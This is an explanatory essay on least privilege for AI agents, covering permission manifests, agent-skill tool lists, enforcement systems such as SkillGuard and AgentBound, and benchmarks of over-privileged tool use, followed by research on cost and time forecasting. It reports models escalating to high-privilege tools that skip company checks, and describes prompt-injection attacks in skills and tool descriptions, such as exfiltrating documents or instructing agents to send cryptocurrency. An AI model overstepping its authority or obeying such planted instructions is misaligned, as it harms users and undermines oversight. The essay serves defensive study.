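Some assumptions will always be missing from the list, so the executor also has to check the plan's expected effects to catch some of the problems that result. After the switch, it can place a test order and look for it in the new database. If the order isn't there, something is wrong, whether the cause is an expired certificate, an address in the code or something nobody thought to list. Because the test comes after the switch, it protects the customers only if the executor can still switch back.

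## Do software developers declare the permissions their programs use?

A list of permissions can be complete, unlike a list of assumptions, because a platform defines a fixed number of permissions. Android 2.2, an early version of Google's phone operating system, had 134. Researchers can therefore compare the permissions a program declares with the ones its code uses, and count both the unneeded permissions and the missing ones. Most of their evidence concerns lists that developers write once for everyone who installs a program, whereas an agent may request permissions for a single task.

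### Least privilege and manifests

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), listed least privilege among their principles for designing secure systems. The principle applies to both users and programs, and it limits the harm from attacks and accidents. With read-only access to the old database, the migration agent can't delete anything there, even if an attacker has hidden an instruction to do so in a customer record.

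To apply the principle, somebody has to know what the job requires. Many platforms rely on the developer, who lists the permissions a program requests in a file called a *manifest* before the program runs. Early versions of Android showed this list to the user when she installed an app, and she could accept all of it or cancel the installation.

Android enforces the manifest outside the app. When an app asks for the phone's contacts, for example, the request goes to a separate system process, which checks whether the app has permission to read them. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) explain that an app could bypass a check inside its own process. The core of the operating system enforces a few permissions directly, including access to the Internet.

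Enforcement affects which mistakes a developer notices. If she forgets to request access to contacts, the feature that needs it fails the first time she tests it, and she adds the permission. If she requests access to the camera and never uses it, the app still works. Most omissions should therefore disappear before release, while unnecessary requests remain.

### Over-requests on Android

To count over-requests, Felt and colleagues first had to find out which permission each Android function required, because the documentation listed permissions for only 78 functions. They modified Android to record every permission check and ran automatically generated tests on its functions, adjusting the tests by hand when a function worked only after certain others had been called. The tests covered 85% of the functions available to apps and found 1,259 that required a permission. They also showed six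 errors in the documentation.

Felt and colleagues' tool, Stowaway, lists the functions that an app's code calls and looks up the permissions those calls need. It counts any other permission in the manifest as unnecessary. About a third of the 940 apps they tested had at least one unnecessary permission. More than half of these apps had only one, and 6% had more than four. They concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege and sometimes failed.

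These counts depend on how well Stowaway traces an app's code. If it misses a call, a permission the app needs looks unnecessary. An unnecessary permission can look necessary if the app contains old code that never runs. Stowaway also counts a permission as necessary if any call needs it, even if the permission allows much more than the app does. By the same measure, a copying tool that fills only one table of the new database would pass with permission to write to all 200.

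### Why developers ask for too much

Felt and colleagues blame unneeded permissions mainly on confusion about Android's permission system. With so little documentation, developers relied on guesses and message boards, and added permissions in the hope of making an app work. Stevens, Ganz and colleagues, in *Asking for (and about) Permissions Used by Android Apps*, also report that programmers often ask about permissions in online forums. A wrong answer there can spread to many apps, because an extra permission never causes a failure that would expose the mistake. For the same reason, a developer who removes a feature can forget to remove its permission from the manifest and not notice.

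Some developers deliberately requested more permissions than their apps used. Before Android 6, users had to approve any update that needed a new permission, so many developers included permissions in the first release that they expected to need later. Since then, apps have asked for sensitive permissions when they first use them, which removes much of the advantage of requesting them early.

*A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models* describes two drawbacks of requesting more permissions than an app needs. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the app gains more access, and people may refuse to install the app. Only the second directly harms the developer, and only if users read the list of permissions.

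According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), earlier research found that requesting too many permissions was also the main error among browser extensions and skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The Alexa research covered 199,295 skills. For extensions, the paper cites a project that tested 48,332 of them for malicious behaviour, using web pages designed to provoke it. This project is weaker evidence of how often ordinary developers request too many permissions.

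### Agent skills reverse the pattern

An *agent skill* is a folder of instructions in ordinary language, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads for relevant tasks. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it. A skill for database migrations might explain how a company names its tables and include a script that compares records. A user installs the skill by copying the folder to where the agent looks for it. The agent can then follow the skill's instructions with whatever access it already has.

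A skill's author can list tools in an optional field called `allowed-tools`. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent can use the listed tools without asking the user to confirm each call. Despite its name, the field doesn't restrict anything, and the agent can still use every other tool, subject to the usual confirmation prompts.

Other software may treat the same list differently, because the standard for skills doesn't specify what an agent's software must do with it (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores the list. By contrast, ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, could perform only the operations in their manifests. Writing such a manifest took programming skill, which was one reason few developers made plugins, whereas anyone who can write instructions can make an agent skill.

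Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. They could read the header that contains the field in 6,061 of them, and only 770 of those, about one in eight, listed any tools. They then compared each list with what the skill's instructions and scripts could make an agent do:

| The list, compared with the skill's capabilities | Skills | Share of the 770 |
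|---|---|---|
| Matches | 166 | 22% |
| Leaves something out | 300 | 39% |
| Includes something unnecessary | 147 | 19% |
| Does both | 157 | 20% |

In total, 457 skills (59%) under-declared and 304 (39%) over-declared. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference from phone apps to enforcement. An Android app couldn't use a permission it hadn't requested, but a skill can use a tool its author never listed.

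The field also cannot express access to passwords and other credentials, so the comparison leaves that out. This is a serious gap because 397 of the 6,309 skills could both read credentials and send data over the network. Four proposals to add credentials or other permissions to the standard were still open in August 2026.

### How much the 59% figure shows

The comparison depends largely on the judgement of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which for most skills read the whole folder and inferred what the skill could do. If the model inferred capabilities too readily, accurate lists would look too short. It found evidence that half of all skills could run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. When the researchers ran nearly all the skills once in a sandbox, only about one in twelve did so. A single run uses only part of a skill, so this doesn't show that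 the model was wrong.

The sandbox runs give some independent support. In those runs, 91 of the skills with lists used at least one capability that the lists could express, and 54 of these used something their list left out. But most skills had no comparison run of the same agent without the skill, so the agent may have taken some of those actions anyway.

A more basic problem is that leaving a tool off the list may not be a mistake. Suppose the author of the migration skill includes a script that empties a table. If she lists shell commands, the agent can run the script without asking. Leaving them out is safer, since the user sees a prompt first, but Pandey and colleagues count the shorter list as an under-declaration because it doesn't cover everything the skill can do. They acknowledge that an under-declaration leaves the prompts in place, while an over-declaration removes prompts for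 tools the skill doesn't need.

Under-declaration was also much more common on ClawHub, where 88% of the lists left something out, than on skillsmp, where 31% did. ClawHub supplied half of the lists but accounted for about three quarters of the under-declarations. The standard's lack of enforcement can't explain this difference, because it applies equally to both sites.

The errors also differed by capability. Developers often left out shell commands and network access, but they over-declared file reading by a similar margin. Pandey and colleagues suggest that developers too readily request capabilities they can easily name and overlook less definite ones. Developers may also list file reading because it seems harmless and listing it saves the user some prompts.

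Nobody outside the project has checked these measurements. Metano Labs, which employs three of the five researchers, built the scanner and has not published the scan reports. The study is good evidence that most skills come with no list and that many lists don't describe what the skill can do, but weaker evidence that authors understate their needs because nothing enforces the lists.

### Generating manifests with a model

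Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could work out a skill's capabilities from its contents instead of relying on the author. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Model Context Protocol servers, the programs that provide tools to an agent. Many of these servers run on the user's own computer with all of the user's access.

AgentBound gives a server an Android-style manifest and runs it in a container, a kind of sandbox. The manifest lists general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and web addresses within those limits. The container blocks all other access, including any kind the manifest doesn't mention.

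To save developers work, a language model reads the server's code and documentation and drafts five manifests. A stronger model then checks the drafts against the code and combines them. This step mostly removes unnecessary capabilities. Generating manifests this way for 296 popular servers, then repeating the process with Android's list of permissions for comparison, cost about $99.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The model's decisions matched theirs in 787 of 816 cases (17 possible capabilities for each server), or 96%. The model's manifest was identical to the researchers' for 28 servers and differed in a single capability for another 14.

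The 96% agreement makes the task look easier than it is, because most servers need only a few capabilities. Across all 296 generated manifests, the four most common capabilities account for about three per server. If the 48 servers are similar, a blank manifest would agree with the humans on roughly 80% of the decisions. A more useful result is that 28 of the 48 manifests matched the humans' exactly, so the other 20 each needed at least one correction, assuming the humans were right.

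In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the model had left out a capability. An omission can stop a server from working under AgentBound, so the developer still has to test the manifest before users rely on it.

Bühler and colleagues also sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers. Seventy-one didn't reply, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it, and 4 were still discussing it. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on a small sample, 17 of the 21 manifests that maintainers had accepted or rejected. No maintainer pointed out a missing capability, but some found the requests too broad. One wrote that his server needed only certain environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords. Another said his server never read local files.

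In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound's container stopped attacks that went beyond the approved permissions. One fake map server secretly switched to a different web address, which the container blocked. AgentBound didn't stop a time server whose description contained instructions for the agent to send cryptocurrency payments through the attacker's account. The time server needed no extra access, because the agent would make the payments with another tool that had permission to do so.

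### Enforcing manifests for skills

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes an enforced manifest for agent skills. Its software intercepts each tool call and compares it with the skill's declared permissions. Shell commands need an extra step because a single command can start a script that reads files, changes code and sends data. Before a shell command runs, a small agent reads it and any scripts it starts, and infers the permissions they need.

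In one example, a skill for editing Word documents contains an extra instruction to make a backup, but the backup script sends the document to an attacker's server. SkillGuard detects that the script needs permission to send data over the web, finds no such permission in the manifest, and blocks the script.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with 50 skills and three agents. Two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the safe version of each skill. The team then ran versions with malicious instructions, some disguised as part of the job and some obvious. The table shows the results without and with SkillGuard. Its last column covers legitimate tasks in the runs with disguised attacks.

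| Agent and model | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% / 54% | 56% / 36% | 92.9% / 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% / 6% | 48% / 14% | 97.6% / 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% / 2% | 6% / 4% | 70.7% / 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% / 20.7% | 36.7% / 18.0% | 87.1% / 80.6% |

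SkillGuard stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Many of the rest used permissions the skill already had. For example, a skill for sending email needs access to the network and to an email service. An attacker can use the same permissions to forward the user's entire inbox, and SkillGuard can't distinguish this from ordinary use. Pan and colleagues suggest also listing permitted web addresses, but that wouldn't help if the attacker's messages went through the same email service. It also wouldn't stop another of the attacks, in which the agent changes politically sensitive words in a document it has permission to edit.

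The researchers automatically approved every permission in the manifests, including those that SkillGuard would normally ask the user about. They therefore expect SkillGuard to stop more attacks in practice, but that depends on whether users notice suspicious requests and refuse them.

Only Codex CLI completed fewer legitimate tasks with SkillGuard, dropping from 40 of 41 to 32. Pan and colleagues think permissions missing from the manifests may have blocked steps the agent needed.

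### Does enforcement decide the direction of error?

AgentBound and SkillGuard complicate the explanation that enforcement leads to over-requests. Both enforce their manifests, yet AgentBound's model-written manifests mostly erred by leaving capabilities out, and SkillGuard's handwritten ones may have done the same. This is probably because Android developers tested their apps under the permission system and corrected their manifests before release, while AgentBound's model had only the code and documentation to work from. If so, enforcement reduces omissions only when whoever writes the manifest runs the program under enforcement and corrects the list.

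Testing finds only the missing permissions that a test run needs. Suppose the migration plan includes a step that returns the application to the old database if a test order fails. If every rehearsal succeeds, that step never runs, and nobody discovers that the agent lacks permission for it until customers are affected. This is a bigger problem for agents than for phone apps, because an agent can take different steps each time. The plan's author therefore has to rehearse failures as well as normal runs.

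Without enforcement, whether an author lists too much or too little depends more on what they gain or lose by listing something. For example, developers use app-store privacy labels to describe what data their apps collect, but the labels don't control access to that data, so an app can collect location data even if its label doesn't mention it. A developer who worries that a long label will put people off has a reason to leave things out. One who doesn't know what an advertising company's code collects may list too much to be safe, or may overlook that code entirely. The lists in agent skills are also wrong in both directions.

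Enforcement doesn't reveal unnecessary permissions, because a program that has them still works. Someone has to compare the declared permissions with a record of what the program used, and remove the unused ones. That is practical for a phone app or a nightly job, which runs many times. A migration happens once, so its trace can show that a permission was unused only after the agent has held it for the whole run. For a plan that runs once, the reviewer has to question unnecessary permissions beforehand, or the executor has to rehearse the job on a copy of the data and grant only the permissions the rehearsals used.

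## Do AI agents ask for more authority than a task needs?

Unlike a developer writing a manifest, an agent can write a new permission list for each task, and it may list the wrong permissions. It may also choose a tool with far more power than the task requires when it already has a weaker one that would work, such as using an administrator's console for a change that an ordinary form could make. An accurate list prevents this only if something stops the agent from using tools outside it.

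### Writing a permission list for a task

In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026), Yan, Weng and colleagues test the first ability with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 command-line tasks. A model sees the instruction and the computer's files, then writes a policy stating which files an agent doing the task may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs test whether the policy allows the task to succeed and whether it allows an attack to succeed.

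Leading models often wrote policies that left out permissions the task needed and also granted access it didn't need, sometimes to sensitive files. Making a model grant less or more access overall would therefore fix one error and worsen the other. Giving the models more time to reason didn't help either. Each model just became more consistent in granting too much or too little, depending on the model.

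Yan and colleagues think it is hard for a model to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single attempt, so they split the job into two steps. The model first reasons through the task and lists everything the task might touch. It then removes each entry it can't justify. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had tended to grant too few permissions, and made attacks less successful for every model tested. The first step would probably help with the database migration too, because working through the backup would show that the file has to be stored somewhere.

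Some tasks have no single correct list of permissions. To look up a colleague's phone number, for example, an agent could read the company directory or the user's own contacts, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports such ties for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, and 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. The tied lists always allowed different operations. A benchmark that accepts only one list can mark a good answer wrong, and a reviewer may have to decide which kind of access she minds less.

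She can also test a doubtful permission by taking it away. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for the instructions that software projects include for coding agents. If the task still passes its tests without a permission that the instructions request, the permission is suspicious. The tests have to be independent of the instructions, because otherwise a malicious instruction could define uploading a file to a stranger as part of the task.

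### Choosing among tools that would all work

ToolPrivBench measures what agents do when they already have more authority than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built its 544 scenarios for *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three standard and three high-privilege, and any one of them can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The standard tools do this through the usual personnel process, with its checks and notifications. One high-privilege tool writes directly to the database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory.

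The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a service being down for maintenance, and the second call succeeds. The high-privilege tools always work on the first call. The agent has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count it as over-privileged if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three standard ones.

The table gives their results for eleven models. The figures for MiniMax, Grok, Gemini and GLM are calculated from the published results for each type of risk.

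| Model | Scenarios with over-privileged selection |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% |
| GLM-5 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% |

Most of this over-reach followed a failure. GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool as its first choice in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A later experiment compared the same scenarios with and without failures. Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked on the first try, and used one prematurely in 56.6% when there were failures.

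The rates depend on the set-up. That later experiment measured 12.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, far below the original 56%, and 18.6% for DeepSeek-v3.2. The five larger models it tested ranked in the same order as before, which suggests that the ranking is more reliable than any single figure.

The measure also doesn't count an agent as over-privileged if it tries each standard tool once before turning to a high-privilege one, even though a second attempt at any standard tool would have worked. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues counted these cases too. Kimi K2.5 escalated prematurely in 18.0% of scenarios but used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%. Whether these later escalations are errors is debatable, since the agent was allowed to use all six tools and real outages can outlast a second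 attempt. But the high-privilege tools often skip checks that the company presumably wants, and the error messages described the failures as temporary.

An agent can also have a low rate because it leaves work unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. For a database migration, many administrators would prefer that report to a job completed with those tools.

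### Vague requests, convenience and unclear limits

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a related choice, with agent skills. The researchers created 60 skills and 174 tools for email, online shopping and files, and ranked them on five levels of privilege, from viewing data to administrative control. In one test, models chose a skill for a request. In another, they received a skill with its full instructions and named the tools they would use. The researchers didn't show the models the privilege levels or ask them to minimise privilege.

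When choosing a skill, the ten models picked one that was too powerful, or gave no usable answer, for 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 52.7% (GPT-5.4) of requests. On clear requests the range was only 3.3% to 16.7%. Three ordinary conditions raised the failure rates sharply:

- **Vague scope.** When the wording of a request suggested a broader job than the user needed, models failed to choose a suitable skill 75–87% of the time.
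- **Convenience.** When a broader tool needed fewer inputs than the narrow ones, they failed to choose suitable tools 75–98% of the time.
- **Unclear limits.** When a request fell near the edge of what the skill allowed, they failed 71–96% of the time.

These figures probably overstate the danger. When a request sounds broad, choosing a broad skill may be reasonable. In the tool test, Li and colleagues count an answer as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the reference set, even one that only reads data, so some of these failures involve extra tools that are harmless.

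They also conclude that models always err towards too much privilege, but their failure rate leaves out answers that were too narrow. Their totals imply that 17–29% of answers in the tool test were too narrow, compared with 44–61% that were over-privileged. Models often chose too little privilege in AuthBench as well.

The stronger finding is that every model went beyond the reference tools in more than 40% of its answers, even though each skill's instructions stated what it permitted.

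### Labelling tools with their privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues tested whether agents choose powerful tools because nobody tells them which tools are powerful. They ran all the ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models, with a label added to each tool's description giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. For example, a standard tool for changing an employee's manager might be labeled "write, cost 3/10", and the tool that writes directly to the database "administer, cost 8/10". The agents were free to ignore the labels.

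The study compared five conditions: no help, labels, an instruction to follow least privilege, labels with the instruction, and a control in which the labels gave each tool's typical response time. It included the control because any extra text can change which tool a model picks. Labels with response times didn't reduce premature escalation for any model. They raised it by 12.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-v3.2, partly because that model then called tools more often instead of giving up.

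Privilege labels reduced premature escalation in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely escalated prematurely even without them. Qwen3.5-397B had the largest drop, 19.3 points, from 38.4% to 19.1%. But most of that drop was a delay, because late escalation rose by 15.1 points.

A scenario in which Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article shows why. Without help, the model tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a high-privilege tool. With labels, it tried all three standard tools, got three errors and then used the same high-privilege tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked.

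The table gives the percentage of scenarios that each model completed without any high-privilege tool.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 41.4 | 63.4 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8 | 21.5 | 39.5 | 51.1 |
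| GPT-5.2 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

Combining labels with the instruction worked best for five models, but GPT-5.2 and Claude did better with the instruction alone. Llama did worse with any addition because it often called nonexistent tools after an error. The instruction was to retry a failed tool or try others at the same level first. That gave it an advantage in ToolPrivBench, where a retry always works, so it may help less where failures last longer.

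The labels were unusually good because their costs separated the standard tools from the high-privilege ones in every scenario. The researchers tested whether worse labels would still help by replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers in 100 scenarios with two small models. Premature escalation fell from 53% to 38% for Qwen3-8B, about as far as with correct labels (40%). For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it fell from 55% to 44%, but correct labels reduced it to 39%. With so few scenarios, each rate is uncertain by about nine points.

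Random mistakes in labels are also easier to tolerate than deliberate ones. A dishonest provider would assign a low cost to the tool it wanted the agent to use, and a model that follows labels would be easier to mislead. Labels therefore have the same weakness as the Model Context Protocol's hints, and they need to come from a trusted source.

### Training agents to use less

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to teach agents to avoid tools with more privileges than a task needs. Yang and colleagues tested a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It raised the refusal rate of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 21.6% to 85.8%, but the rate at which the model chose over-privileged tools also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. When they instead trained Qwen3-8B on scenarios much like the benchmark's and rewarded it for finishing with standard tools, it chose over-privileged tools less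 often, with the rate falling from 64.9% to 27.0%.

The benefit may not extend far beyond the training tasks. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks of their own. On similar tasks, the share it completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. On ToolPrivBench, its rate of over-privileged selection barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. That rate fell to 38.1% only after training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on the benchmark, and to 26.7% when the prompt also included a least-privilege instruction.

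AI companies have since replaced several of the models in these studies. Parkinson and colleagues drafted their labels with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the Claude model they tested was the older Sonnet 4.6. FORTIS covers somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also have successors. None of these experiments tested the successors. The FORTIS results give little reason to assume that newer models are better, since GPT-5.5 chose over-privileged tools slightly more often than GPT-5.4 (47.9% against 43.8%).

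### Deriving a list and enforcing it

If an agent can't reliably restrain itself, other software can restrict it, but the permissions usually granted online are too broad for this. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that to send $100 to Bob, a user typically has to let the agent make transfers in general. They propose authorising only the operations that the user's request implies.

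Several systems work towards this. Conseca generates a policy for each task. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), Progent uses ordinary code to check every tool call against rules about tools and their inputs. A rule could, for example, allow a transfer only if the recipient is Bob and the amount is at most $100. MiniScope works out which permissions include which others, so that nobody has to write the policy by hand. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), it gets this hierarchy from the OAuth settings of online services. For instance, a calendar service's settings might show that permission to manage events includes permission to read them, so an agent that only has to find a free hour could get only the read permission.

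*MasDrift* (2026) describes one such design in more detail. A separate agent reads the user's original request and the list of tools, and writes one rule for each tool. The rule sets the tool's permitted scope and whether an agent may use it now, only after approval, or never. Software then checks each tool call and allows it, asks for confirmation or blocks it. If an agent passes part of the job to another agent, the rules can become narrower but never wider.

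The check is reliable, but if a language model writes the list of permissions, it can make the errors that AuthBench revealed. A missing permission then blocks a step, while an unnecessary one remains available to the agent or an attacker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a request can be ambiguous, and that an attacker who manipulates the prompt may obtain a broader list than the user intended.

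Withholding a permission altogether has a clear advantage because, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues, an agent can't misuse a password it never received, however capable it is. But it also can't use the password if the task turns out to need it, so *Authorization Architectures* says researchers should count wrongly blocked actions as well as prevented attacks. The paper notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems, which makes it hard to compare how many tasks Progent, MiniScope and Conseca each stop agents from completing.

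Experiments with other restrictions give only a rough idea of how much useful work a task-specific list of permissions would block. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under limits on network access, files and administrator rights, without telling the agents about the limits. The effect on performance and expense varied by model. Results also varied under SkillGuard's enforced manifests, where only one of three agents completed fewer legitimate tasks. The limits in *Permission Denied* were general security policies, so a list fitted to the task might block useful work less often, or more often if it omitted something essential.

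An agent may be able to continue its task after a call is blocked. If the migration agent's copying tool fails and the approved list excludes the administrator's console, the agent can retry the tool or ask for permission to use the console. If it asks, the administrator decides whether a maintenance outage is a good enough reason to grant permission.

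## How accurate are people's estimates of cost and duration?

The migration plan has a budget of 40 dollars and two hours. If those figures are forecasts rather than caps, the administrator has to decide how much to trust them. People have been making such forecasts for much longer than AI agents have, so their record is a reasonable standard for judging an agent's forecasts.

### Predictions about everyday work

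In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the *planning fallacy*, in which people expect their own project to go as planned even though they know most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested this in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 university students when they would hand in their honours theses, then asking other students about smaller tasks.

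| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Schoolwork planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Personal tasks planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| Schoolwork planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |

The averages cover only finished tasks, so they understate the delays. The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and only about half had finished by that date.

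The students seem to have believed their predictions. Those planning the coming week were 74% certain, on average, of finishing their schoolwork on time, and they were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check.

Their predicted times for the theses still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A reviewer could use such estimates to judge which of two jobs will take longer, even if both estimates are too low.

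Kahneman and Tversky argue that people underestimate how long a task will take because they imagine how they will do it and neglect how long similar tasks took. To test this, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting. Plans for the work made up 71% of their thoughts, past experiences 7%, and possible problems 3%. When the students recalled earlier delays, they gave more temporary and specific causes for their own than for their friends', which made the past seem less relevant.

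In an experiment, 123 students predicted when they would finish a one-hour computer assignment due in one or two weeks. One group only made a prediction, and was 1.3 days too optimistic on average. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, and was still a day too optimistic. A third group also worked out what date their usual habits implied for this assignment, and described how they might end up finishing on that date. Their average prediction was almost exactly right.

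However, individual predictions in all three groups were wrong by about two days. Unlike the others', the third group's errors went in both directions, so they would partly cancel out for a company that pays for many jobs, but this would do little for a single migration.

### Software projects

Software developers' estimates are also too low on average. Jørgensen's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014) puts the typical overrun at about 30%, with little improvement since the 1980s. At that rate, the migration estimated at 40 dollars would cost 52. Moløkken and Jørgensen's earlier *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* found that 60–80% of projects took more effort or time than planned. The average overrun in most surveys was 30–40%, far below the 89% reported by the Standish Group, a consultancy. Jørgensen thinks the consultancy's early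 samples contained too many troubled projects.

Some overruns come from how clients choose bids rather than from optimism. According to Jørgensen, developers tend to underestimate when firms compete on price, but not when they work for their own company, where they may even overestimate. Suppose a job will cost 100,000 dollars and five firms estimate 80,000, 90,000, 100,000, 110,000 and 120,000. The average estimate is right, but a client who picks the lowest gets a 25% overrun. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. The same thing could happen in Drexler's open agency if the critics chose the plan with the lowest estimated cost from among many.

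Estimates also move towards any figure the estimator hears first, such as the client's budget, and Jørgensen reports that researchers have found no reliable way to undo this. An administrator who wants a colleague's honest estimate should therefore ask for it before mentioning her budget.

A range can show how uncertain an estimate is, but people make their ranges too narrow. When software developers are 90% confident that a range will contain the actual effort, it does so only about 60–70% of the time. *Better Sure than Safe?*, by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, describes a study in which student programmers' 98% ranges contained the actual effort 60% of the time. Training raised this to only about 70%.

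Developers rarely get the feedback they need to improve their estimates. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at more than 100 projects in six organisations. About 30% had ranges for individual activities, but only three projects had recorded actual effort in a form that the researchers could compare with those ranges. An agent's trace could make this comparison much easier if it records time and spending for the same steps as the plan.

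### Large projects and deliberate understatement

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, found much bigger errors. On average, railways cost 44.7% more than forecast and carried 51.4% fewer passengers, according to his figures in Crikey's *Why do transport projects always run over cost estimates* (2013). A line with both errors would cost about three times as much per passenger as planned. Road traffic, by contrast, was 9.5% higher than forecast on average.

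Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from *strategic misrepresentation*, in which promoters deliberately understate costs or overstate benefits to win approval. Better data can correct an honest mistake but won't stop someone who benefits from a low figure. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl examined the estimates that governments used when deciding whether to build in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002). They concluded that error could not explain the underestimates and that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying".

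He argues that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, yet overruns had stayed high for 70 years. He also cites interviews. In ENR's *Misrepresentation drives projects*, a traffic forecaster describes how a minister pressures advisers, who pressure consultants, until the forecasts get "talked up".

The argument from learning is weaker than it looks, because Buehler's students remained optimistic even after recalling their own delays, and they had nothing to gain by deceiving anyone. Overruns could also persist without lying if governments tend to approve the projects with the lowest estimates. An article in Access Magazine suggests that promoters may be so convinced of a project's value that they subconsciously arrive at figures to support it. The interviews are more direct evidence of intent, but they can't show how much of the average overrun is deliberate.

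Other critics, including Peter Love, a professor who works on infrastructure, dispute how Flyvbjerg measures and explains overruns (TransportXtra, *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*). Much of the dispute is about which starting point to measure from. If a government approves a railway at $100 million, signs contracts for $130 million and pays $143 million, the overrun is 43% measured from approval but only 10% measured from the contracts. Critics also point to changes in scope. If the government adds four stations after approval, the railway will cost more even if the estimate was right for the original line.

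Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied that researchers should use one consistent baseline and keep extreme cases in their data, because very large overruns are a normal part of the pattern. They regard bias as the root cause, and changes in scope and complexity as secondary. They measure overruns from the early estimate rather than the later contract, which suits reviewers because the early estimate is what they see when they approve a plan. But an overrun measured this way doesn't show whether the planner was dishonest, too optimistic or asked to build something bigger.

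### Forecasting from similar projects

*Reference-class forecasting* replaces the planner's picture of how the work will go with a record of how similar work went. For the migration, it takes four steps:

1. **Choose the reference class.** The company finds ten earlier migrations of similar size.
2. **Compare each estimate with its outcome.** Dividing the actual time by the estimated time gives 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.5.
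3. **Choose an acceptable risk.** The median is 1.25, so half of the jobs took longer than 1.25 times their estimate. Nine of the ten took no more than twice their estimate.
4. **Adjust the new estimate.** The planner's two hours become two and a half hours at the median. If the administrator accepts roughly a one-in-ten risk of running over, she closes the web shop for four hours.

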